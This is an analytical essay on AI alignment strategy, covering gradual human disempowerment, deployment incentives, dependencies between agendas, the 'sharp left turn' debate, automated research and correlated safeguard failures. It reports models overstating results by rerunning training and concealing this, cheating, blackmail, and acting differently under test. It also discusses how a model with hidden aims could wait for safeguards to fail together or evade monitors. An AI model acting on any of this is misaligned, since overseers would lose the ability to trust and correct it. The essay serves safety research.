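People keep institutions serving their interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people's work matters more, though it is less visible. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. States educate their citizens and give them rights partly because they need skilled workers,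 taxpayers and willing soldiers.

AI could weaken this influence step by step. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that kept slower human managers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which workers compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. As pay shrank, people would matter less to companies as consumers and to the state as taxpayers. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might end up in the same position. Armies would face similar pressure to adopt AI, because refusing a better system during an arms race may look irresponsible.

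Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of influence falls. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach a wider audience than ever, but have little power within modern states. In the severe one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford even necessities in an economy that looks prosperous. They quote Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control in a way that led to extinction, and placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate, and it is more pessimistic than their argument requires.

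The state could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and would have to rely on its goodwill. If one country accepted slower growth to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least say. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as how many major corporate decisions AIs make, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from gradually losing influence.

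In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out resistance. In this account, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response changes the outcome, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, different rules in different countries, and possibly major conflict before the technology reaches the level people fear.

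This is a good objection to the view that displacement is inevitable, and governments had begun to react by 2026 with new laws and voluntary accords. But people need leverage to resist. A strike works if the employer needs the strikers, and a protest works better if the police might sympathise. People would have to resist while institutions still needed them, when the changes would mostly look like better services and higher growth. Jedlička's alternative is also worrying, since major conflict over AI could do great harm.

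*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, as a ministry does when it uses AI but could still run its offices without it. But if nobody remembers how the offices ran and the country would starve while people relearned it, the minister has no realistic way to use the right to switch the system off.

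Delegation would also make a later mistake more dangerous. Carlsmith points out that an AI can sabotage a laboratory's computer security more easily if it already does most of the security work. If a society had handed its companies, courts and armies to obedient systems and someone then built a disobedient one, the society would have little left to defend itself with.

### Stopping halfway

Somebody might well build a disobedient system even if safe methods existed. Krueger argues that the incentives are worst when a system is partly aligned. A badly aligned system is not very useful, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system starts doing valuable work. At this stage, which Krueger calls the "ditch of danger", developers have a huge incentive to deploy the system even though they still don't understand how it works and can't fully trust it.

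The incentive exists because the developer receives the profit while everyone shares the risk. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people, that is 8,000 deaths on average. But the developer's own risk of dying is only one in a million, which many people would accept for a billion dollars. Krueger thinks everyone would probably die very quickly if such systems existed. Tiny risks add up, as in Critch's example of a million operations, but Krueger's conclusion requires either a great many such systems or a higher risk from each.

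If every technical agenda succeeded, developers would know how to align their systems, but that success wouldn't make them do it. The last part of the safety work may take months and add nothing that customers notice. A developer could know exactly how to align a superintelligence and still build one before finishing that work, because a competitor was close behind.

Alignment methods that needed fewer resources would help, up to a point. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer makes a one-time sacrifice and then has an aligned system. Much of the work is making sure that the system is safe, and some of it takes human time. Colleagues can take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, whereas an AI that was improving itself might take its next step within milliseconds. So the faster AI gets, the more a developer gives up by stopping to think.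 Perfect scalable oversight would remove part of this delay, since AIs could check each other's work at their own speed, but people would still need time to decide what they wanted.

### One person, one system

All these dangers involve more than one person or more than one AI. Critch argues that alignment research usually studies how to get a single AI to do what a single person or institution wants, which he calls the single/single case. In the multi/single case, one system serves many people, and someone has to weigh their wishes against each other. In the multi/multi case, many people and institutions run many systems that affect one another, as they would in a real economy.

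Critch accepts that the single/single case is a good first step, but he worries that researchers will stop there. Most AI researchers used to treat more capable systems as a stepping stone to safe and useful ones, and they were slow to ask how society would use their work. He thinks alignment researchers may be making the same mistake one step later. Studying many AIs together isn't enough either, because AIs that cooperate well with each other could more easily leave people out.

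*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows how the single/single case can go wrong once a bystander is present. In one example, an assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. It serves the manager well and has no goal of hindering her colleagues, but they can no longer arrange their own meetings.

To measure this loss, they use an agent's empowerment, which is the mutual information between its actions and the state of the world some steps later:

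E(s) = I(actions; later state | current state s).

Suppose a bystander on a grid picks one of four moves at random, and each leads to a different square. Her move determines which of four equally likely squares she ends up on, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant blocks two of the moves with boxes, she stays where she is half the time, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If it blocks all four, she can't move and her empowerment is zero. Yang and colleagues add up these values over a whole episode, giving later ones less weight. They say an assistant disempowers the bystander if her total is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

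The experiment trained assistants to increase their own user's empowerment in many randomly generated grids. Depending on the conditions, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the grids. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so designers could reduce the harm by changing the objective. The grids are too simple to predict how often this would happen in an office, and the simulated bystanders never adapt or complain, as real colleagues would. But the experiment confirms that the harm can occur without anyone intending it, and that a test of whether the assistant serves its user would not reveal it.

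In 2024 Critch argued more broadly that any technical advance in safety or alignment can be dangerous, depending on who uses it. An obedient AI can help its user build an unsafe one. Interpretability can speed up development, and a truthful system will give correct answers to someone building something dangerous. When a reader suggested that research on aligning AI with human flourishing might be an exception, Critch supported the aim but did not agree that it was an exception. In his view, checking whether any purely technical field will help requires a model of how companies, governments and other people will use the results.

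One critic replied that this depends on what "alignment" means. If an obedient AI destroys the world on someone's orders, we could say that alignment succeeded and things went wrong anyway. The critic also thought it reasonable to work on obedience without a model of the AI's users, for anyone who considers accidental catastrophe much more likely than deliberate misuse.

The disagreement depends on how much a breakthrough in obedience would increase misuse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 30% and the chance of one from misuse is 5%, so the chance of avoiding both is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. If the breakthrough cuts the first risk to 5% and raises the second to 15%, the chance of avoiding both rises to about 81%, as the critic would expect. But if it raises the risk of misuse to 40%, the chance falls to 57%. The definition of alignment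 affects how people classify a catastrophe but not how likely it is. Estimating how much misuse would increase requires some idea of who will have the systems and what they will want, so even the critic's position relies on a rough social model.

### Could safe superhuman help solve the rest?

The best reply is that people would have AI to help them face these dangers. Carlsmith cares most about what he calls transition benefits, the help a well-directed superintelligence could give with the arrival of advanced AI. It could design the next generation of systems safely, or warn people that it couldn't. It could also improve governance and coordination, help people think through hard ethical choices, and deal with urgent threats, including those from careless developers. Carlsmith thinks AI short of superintelligence could provide much of this.

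Even the pessimists count on help from AI. Herd needs AI to enforce his moratorium. Kulveit and colleagues want AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, and better tools for forecasting and collective decisions. A commenter on Herd's post noted that every party to a conflict would have superhuman advice. If a race to strike first would obviously end in disaster, and a cooperative solution existed, every party's advisers would presumably say so.

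The advice is only useful to people who want to follow it. It might persuade two governments that fear each other but would both prefer peace. It would not stop a plotter who expects to win a coup, because that person wants advice on how to win.

Advice can also come too late. Suppose a careful laboratory is six months ahead of a careless rival. In one month its AI designs a reliable way to verify how every country uses its chips, but governments need two years to negotiate the agreement and install the equipment. The plan takes effect after 25 months, 19 months after the rival catches up. A better AI that finished the design in a day would hardly change the result, unless it also found a plan that people could carry out faster. The laboratory would do better to share its safety methods with the rival at once, as Carlsmith suggests, because most developers don't want to lose control either.

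This makes the reply strongest against gradual displacement, where AI becomes a useful adviser long before people lose their influence. The reply is fairly strong against proliferation while there are few holders, and weakens as their number grows. Its strength against a coup depends on whether legislators, courts and loyal forces have comparable systems before the plotter acts. It fails against a careless rival once the rival's system has escaped or the rival holds too much of the world's power.

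Relying on AI advice is also risky, because people who follow advice they can no longer assess are giving up the influence they want to protect. Carlsmith expects that AIs may soon make choices for people that they struggle to understand, and may know better than they do what they would want. People would then be tempted to leave more and more to the AIs. Carlsmith doesn't rule out handing over completely some day, but he wants people to use AI to understand their situation first.

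### Systems that have interests

If some AIs have interests of their own, technical success would not ensure that people treated them well. Control could mean confining unwilling workers. Developers could avoid that by building systems that enjoy serving, but it is debatable whether that is any better than coercion. Carlsmith mentions that people may one day give AIs protections, resources or a part in politics because the AIs deserve them. That could be right, but it would also reduce people's share of influence and might hasten their displacement.

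### The six test failures

These verdicts assume that every developer can use the safe methods, that careful developers do, and that most systems serve whoever operates them. Harmful orders and gradual displacement therefore get worse verdicts than under value learning, where the AIs were assumed to care about everyone.

| Test failure | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | Removed | The company can make sure that its server model does what it wants. Developers who skip the methods come under "a careless rival". |
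| Wrong target | Removed | The health service's model understands that the service wants sick people treated. It may still serve its own patients at the expense of another hospital's. |
| Harmful orders | Untouched | The general's AI does what he intends, and he no longer needs soldiers who might refuse. |
| A careless rival | Reduced | The rival can adopt proven methods, and cheaper ones will tempt it to. It may still deploy a partly aligned system to save time. |
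| Gradual displacement | Untouched | Every AI does what its company or ministry wants, and those institutions compete with each other. |
| Unnoticed errors | Reduced | Correct judgements expose the flaw in the safety test if someone asks whether the test could miss a dangerous successor. |

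## Which agendas need another agenda to succeed first?

The technical agendas rely on each other, and we can't see how much if we assume they all succeed at once. The table shows what each agenda would need from the others before its own success made people much safer.

| Agenda | Needs from interpretability | Needs from scalable oversight | Needs from control | Needs from value learning | Needs from governance |
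|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | – | AI readers that report honestly on more explanations than people can read | Nothing | A good target to write into the model | Developers who act on the findings |
| Scalable oversight | Evidence that the model isn't holding back, or behaving differently when nobody scores it | – | A barrier that stops the model from acting before its score arrives | A standard for what judges should reward | Developers who wait for the verdict |
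| Control | Signs that a model is hiding its abilities, and later a reason to trust its successor | Correct judgements of work that the trusted models can't follow | – | Nothing | Developers who stop at the ceiling |
| Value learning | A check on which values the model has learned | Correct labels for cases too complicated for people | Protection while the values may still be wrong | – | An accepted decision about whose values count |
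| Governance | Evidence that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Auditors who can follow the developers' work | Precautions that a law can require and an inspector can check | Nothing | – |

Few of these dependencies require one agenda to finish before another starts. For example, governments could begin a halt without any technical progress, but they would need some progress to end it safely.

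In another essay from his 2025 series, Carlsmith describes three things that can make AI development safer: progress in making systems safe, a limited ability to estimate how dangerous they are, and restraint. Better safety techniques don't help developers who run into a danger they haven't detected. The technical agendas mostly improve these techniques, though interpretability also improves the estimates of danger. Restraint has to come from governance or from the developers' own caution.

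### The strongest needs

All four technical agendas need developers to pay the safety tax. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers one thing the tax pays for, the oversight of AI agents inside the company. One system checks what agents are about to do and can block it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that agents made in August. Because blocks are so rare, a rival that skipped such checks would save money and, most of the time, notice no difference.

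Enforced standards need tests that measure safety, but evaluators are better at measuring capability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a case from April 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI released a public version with safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests from anyone the company had not vetted. Officials learned from the institute's result what to worry about, but not whether the safeguards were good enough.

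Control depends on accurate measures of capability, because its guarantee holds only up to a certain capability level. A test score gives only a lower bound, since the model may be holding back or the testers may not have found the best way to use it. An organisation that underestimates a model could therefore pass that level without knowing it, and the model may already be too capable for the weaker systems that monitor it. The evaluation organisation METR works on such measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

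Interpretability needs someone to choose a target for the system, but developers can do this without waiting for value learning to supply a theory of human values. They could choose an easier target, such as the user's intention, as Wentworth suggested. The system would then serve whoever used it, so interpretability would have to depend on governance for protection against malicious users.

Scalable oversight depends on training that generalises, because correct scores cover only the cases that someone scores. Stuart Armstrong gave an example in an exchange that Nate Soares published in 2022. A classifier is trained on pictures of faces with words written on them, and in every picture the word matches the expression. Its scores don't show whether it learned to look at the faces or to read the words, and the two rules give different answers for a smiling face with "SAD" written on it.

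Armstrong wanted the system to notice that both rules fit and keep both as candidates. It could then act cautiously or ask a person. Soares thought that asking about ambiguous data was worthwhile, but that it didn't show how to make a very capable AI pursue the right candidate. Armstrong replied that asking was a minor part of the plan, and that the hard part was getting an AI to produce a set of candidates that included at least one that people could survive.

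### From a law to its last assumption

Suppose a law bars a company from letting a model run its servers until the developer proves the model is safe. The developer cites a test in which the model worked through 3,000 simulated shifts and never tried to copy itself elsewhere. If the shifts were independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the model would try to copy itself in fewer than about one in a thousand shifts of the same kind.

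The proof depends on the last four words, because the result applies to real shifts only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that recognises simulations could pass 3,000 of them and still copy itself during its first real shift. More tests of the same kind can't support the assumption, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

One source is the model's internals. Researchers could check whether the model represents the shift as a test, and whether suppressing that representation changes its behaviour, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they also need to know that their tools work, and alignment audits show only that the tools can find planted secrets. Researchers have to assume that the tools would also find an aim that arose by itself. This is another assumption about generalisation, but it may be safer, because a tool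 has no motive to behave differently during a test.

Theory could provide a different kind of support, by proving that building a system a certain way leads to certain behaviour. A commenter on Soares's post had designed an agent that provably would not try to kill everyone if its operators set one parameter high enough, and that would eventually reach at least human-level intelligence. But the proof doesn't cover the models companies sell. It assumes that the agent's hypotheses include a true description of the world, and the commenter acknowledged that nobody could run the design in its present form.

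The law therefore depends on research that may not exist when the law takes effect. Until that research exists, legislators could require precautions that an inspector can check, such as denying the model access to the backups.

### Soares's claim that plans share one missing piece

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares also criticises the assumption that good behaviour will carry over, but on broader grounds. He argues that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects some system to become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, just as people reached the moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering. He calls this transition the "sharp left turn" and expects the system's good behaviour to break down when it happens.

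His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes whose hunger and sexual desire led them to leave more descendants. When those descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept the same desires and invented contraception instead of adopting reproduction as their goal.

Soares also suggests that the difference arises because many tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, so many parts of training push a system towards them. For example, an AI that gets its sums wrong will do badly at both accounting and engineering. No comparable pressure pushes its goals towards the ones people want, because clear thinking is useful for almost any goal. Clear thinking may even work against trained habits such as accepting shutdown, since a system that has been switched off can't pursue its goal.

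He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. The AI lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI's skills still work in the outside world, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed other researchers' plans and judged that at least nine assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. Some of the researchers replied.

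The first plan was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was plotting against them. Soares objected that researchers don't know how to keep a very capable AI pursuing any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the work on truthful AI, answered that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped that institutions for truthful AI would leave society better prepared, and that truthfulness would attract people who wouldn't otherwise work on alignment. He said he couldn't see the hard part clearly and feared that working on it too early would miss the point.

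The second plan, eliciting latent knowledge, comes from Christiano's research group. Developers would train a reporter alongside an AI to reveal what the AI knows, including whether it is considering deception. Soares objected that an AI might gain abilities outside the training process, as humanity gained most of its technology through culture rather than genes, and that the training could then fail to correct it in time. He also objected that the AI's concepts might change too quickly for the reporter to keep interpreting them.

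Christiano replied that his group already studies several such routes. An AI might search for good strategies internally, work out how to think better, or invent new algorithms with alignment problems of their own. He thought some of these were real difficulties but saw none that defeated the approach, and he asked Soares for a concrete example of thinking that would defeat it. Wentworth objected that stating a problem concretely can be the hardest part of solving it. Christiano said he wanted only a story about how a particular plan would fail, not a formal statement. He compared himself to a cryptographer who defends against known attacks because that is how people learn about security in general. Wentworth largely accepted this.

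The third, more an attitude than a plan, was to train the AI with the known dangers in mind and hope for the best. Soares attributed it to people with intuitions like those of Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo. Shah answered that he considered the sharp left turn unlikely. He argued that natural selection involved no attempt to make people care about reproduction itself, so the fact that they don't is weak evidence about what developers could achieve by trying. His plan was to strengthen oversight until it could detect problems in both a model's results and its reasoning, and he thought this might change which kinds of capabilities the model developed. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

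Much of this disagreement is about where new abilities will come from. If they come from training, people have a chance to correct a model's aims at every step. But if a model acquires them later through its own thinking, its aims may go uncorrected. Oversight, value learning and control could then all depend on a solution to that problem, which none of them provides.

Soares treated ambitious interpretability as a partial exception. He thought it would help if the tools still worked after the transition, the AI's design allowed people to redirect it, and people understood the AI well enough to do so. He doubted all three and expected interpretability to be "a force-multiplier that awaits some other plan".

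### What has happened since

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a weaker version of his claim. Models trained against particular kinds of misbehaviour still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations, as Anthropic found with blackmail. In GPT-5.6 Sol, greater skill did not bring a matching improvement in honesty. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.8 on a test of command-line work, while OpenAI's own documentation acknowledged that it sometimes cheats.

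Other results count against the claim. Anthropic's training on ethical advice carried over to dilemmas that looked nothing like the training examples, so alignment can generalise. Capabilities have also generalised less evenly than the term "sharp turn" suggests, since models are still much better at automatically scored tasks than at open-ended research.

None of this settles what would happen in a transition that hasn't occurred. Soares predicted that models would do better on alignment tests before the transition and that this would falsely reassure people. He acknowledged that his view had the "inconvenient property" of giving sceptics little new evidence until it was too late, but said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. The evidence so far is a good reason not to assume that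 good behaviour will carry over to new situations, but it is only weak evidence about whether that behaviour would collapse suddenly.

### Everyone plans to use AI researchers

Researchers who disagree about Soares's claim often agree that AI should work on the problems they can't solve themselves. Carlsmith lists automated alignment researchers among the intermediate goals that could make the remaining work easier. Christiano hopes AI will find a way to control superintelligence, and proponents of control want to use confined models for safety research. By Carlsmith's account, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer a global pause followed by enhancing human intelligence, one of the few strategies that don't rely on AI to do the research.

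This creates a circular dependency. People need oversight to judge AI researchers' work, control in case those researchers are misaligned, and enough time to use the results, but they also hope that AI researchers will improve oversight and control. The dependency is harmless if existing methods are good enough to supervise a modestly capable AI researcher, whose work then makes it possible to supervise a more capable one. The approach fails if the first useful AI researcher is already too capable to supervise, or if it makes errors that nobody notices.

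Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic started with about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so the figure is itself a product of automated research. The figure also covers all of the company's AI research, and progress in making models more capable doesn't show that AI can do alignment research equally well.

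The company's oversight also depends on AI. Each week another monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of completed work for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the AI picks the transcripts that most need human review.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a recent human technique that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

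Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their records show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

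Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and chips for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

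Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AIs. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later raised, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed the research. In this case the oversight was better than the research, so better oversight alone would not have fixed the papers.

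The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the setup is a less likely explanation. Models are also improving quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

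Kirgis and colleagues also list experiments in which agents beat human experts. One is on training strong models under weaker supervisors, an alignment problem where a program can score the results. Automated research is therefore likely to help soonest with the parts of alignment that people can already measure. For the other parts, automated research depends on the same oversight it is supposed to improve.

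If AI took over research completely, solving alignment would also depend on governance. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is least certain whether alignment could be solved if AI fully improved itself, because rare cases of misalignment might become more frequent and less understood with each generation. The company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing so that alignment research can keep up.

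### When one agenda damages another

Progress in one agenda can also make another less effective. The clearest example involves models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which may let a monitor spot a bad intention before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, argues that this opportunity is valuable but fragile. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write better-looking reasoning and still misbehave. The paper recommends that developers track how much the reasoning reveals and consider this when choosing how to train and deploy a model.

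The same problem can affect any monitor, including one that reads a model's internals. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden aim, and a monitor flags 18 of those 20 and none of the others. Two of the 82 models that pass, or about 2.4%, have a hidden aim. The developers then train the 18 flagged models until the monitor no longer flags them. If half lose the aim and half learn to hide it, 11 models still have a hidden aim. All 100 models now pass, so the share of passing models with a hidden aim has risen from 2.4% to 11%.

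The developers could instead discard the 18 flagged models and train replacements from scratch, again discarding any that the monitor flags. A model that passed would still carry a risk of about 2.4%, but the developers would need about 22 extra training runs. Keeping the monitor informative therefore adds to the safety tax, and a company in a race will be tempted to train against the monitor instead.

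If a law bars a company from selling a model until it passes a particular test, the company has a stronger reason to train the model on anything that raises its score. A regulator could keep the test secret, but citizens who want to hold the regulator to account have good reason to ask for publication. Models may also learn a published test from their training data. Epoch AI ran into this problem within months. By the time it finished its report, newer models appeared to have memorised the paper containing the answer, so their scores no longer showed whether they could invent anything. Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem by using two unpublished papers, but one is now public, and they can't release the full records for the other until it is published.

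## Would the agendas fail together, and which problems do few of them address?

No agenda prevents every kind of failure, so a developer may want to use several at once, hoping that if one safeguard fails, another will work. Engineers call this defence in depth. Nuclear power plants, for example, combine reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans. According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this principle when describing their approach to safety. How much defence in depth helps depends on whether the safeguards fail at different times.

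### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Suppose a developer has ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and the developer would be better off with a single safeguard that failed 1% of the time.

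Real safeguards probably lie somewhere between these extremes. One simple way to describe them is to add a common cause, a single condition that makes all of them fail at once. Let c be the probability of the common cause. When it is absent, each of n safeguards fails independently with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is then

P = c + (1 − c) × p^n.

With c = 0.02, p = 0.1 and n = 5, the risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 2%, and the common cause accounts for more than 99.9% of it.

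| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, with no common cause | Chance that all fail, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00000001% |

Adding safeguards beyond the third, or making each of five safeguards twice as reliable, barely reduces the risk, whereas halving c halves it.

Developers could easily miss the common cause if they tested each safeguard separately. Each would fail in 11.8% of trials instead of 10%, and developers couldn't tell why from that figure alone. Even testing the safeguards together would miss the common cause if it arises only in real use.

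Testing safeguards in pairs helps, but it doesn't show how often all of them would fail together. Suppose a developer runs three safeguards through 1,000 trials. Each fails 100 times, and each pair fails together 10 times, as independence predicts. If all three were independent, we would expect them to fail together once. But the same results are possible if all three fail together 10 times, or never.

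The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance, whereas a model with hidden aims may be able to choose when to act. Five independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at one opportunity in 100,000. If the model has a thousand opportunities a day, all five will fail together about once every 100 days, and if it can recognise when that happens, it only has to wait. Developers can make this harder by limiting what the model can learn about its safeguards, but they can't treat the multiplied probability as the risk from a model that is looking for such an opportunity.

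### Shared mistakes in software and language models

Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work that focused on which alignment techniques fail together. Researchers have measured shared failures in simpler cases, starting with ordinary software.

Engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the answer most versions gave. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

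In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, then ran the 48 that passed 200 tests on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

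Many of the shared failures came from one geometrical shortcut. Part of the task was to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would cover them. Different agents made this mistake in different languages, so using different tools did not ensure that the programs failed in different ways. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

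Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on that same number of inputs, 419. Voting had removed most of the isolated mistakes and left the shared one, much as the formula would predict. Voting could likewise fail to correct three AI monitors that all worked from one mistaken definition of sabotage.

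Many proposed safeguards use language models as judges, critics or monitors, so they could fail together if those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A monitor from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems, and the problem may grow as models improve.

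*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examines how often all the available models fail on the same problem. This rate limits any system that picks one of the models' answers, because it can't pick a right answer if there isn't one. Chen proved that correlations between pairs of models don't determine the rate, for the reason the three safeguards illustrate, and then measured it with 67 models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), every model was wrong. A statistical model fitted to every pair of models predicted only 2.3%.

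The difference suggests a common cause that comparisons between pairs miss. But the difference rests on only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by all 67 models. Neither experiment involved a safety failure, so neither gives a value of c for alignment. But they make it unreasonable to assume that c is zero just because the safeguards come from different makers.

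### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai tried to find out where alignment techniques share weaknesses by reasoning through them one at a time. Three of their seven techniques are debate, iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalisation. The other four are:

- *Human feedback.* People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Companies use this routinely.
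- *AI feedback.* Another AI does the rating, following rules that people have written.
- *Representation engineering.* Researchers find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- *Scientist AI.* Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that explains observations and answers questions, and says how sure it is, but doesn't pursue goals in the world.

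They compared these with seven conditions under which a technique might not provide safety:

1. *Safety tax.* Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs.
2. *Capability growth.* AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump.
3. *Early deception.* Models become deceptively aligned early in their training.
4. *Collusion.* AIs that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
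5. *Emergent misalignment.* Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the original experiment, the task was writing insecure code.
6. *Hard evaluation.* Judging a piece of work is about as difficult as producing it.
7. *Dangerous generalisation.* A model behaves well in training, but what it has learned leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

In the table, "prone" means that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. The ratings are the same in the October 2025 preprint and the version Dung and Mai published in July 2026.

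| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Prone | Prone | No | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| AI feedback | No | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
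| Debate | Unclear | Prone | No | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Prone | No | No | No | Prone |
| Scientist AI | Prone | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Prone | No | No | No | No | No | Prone |

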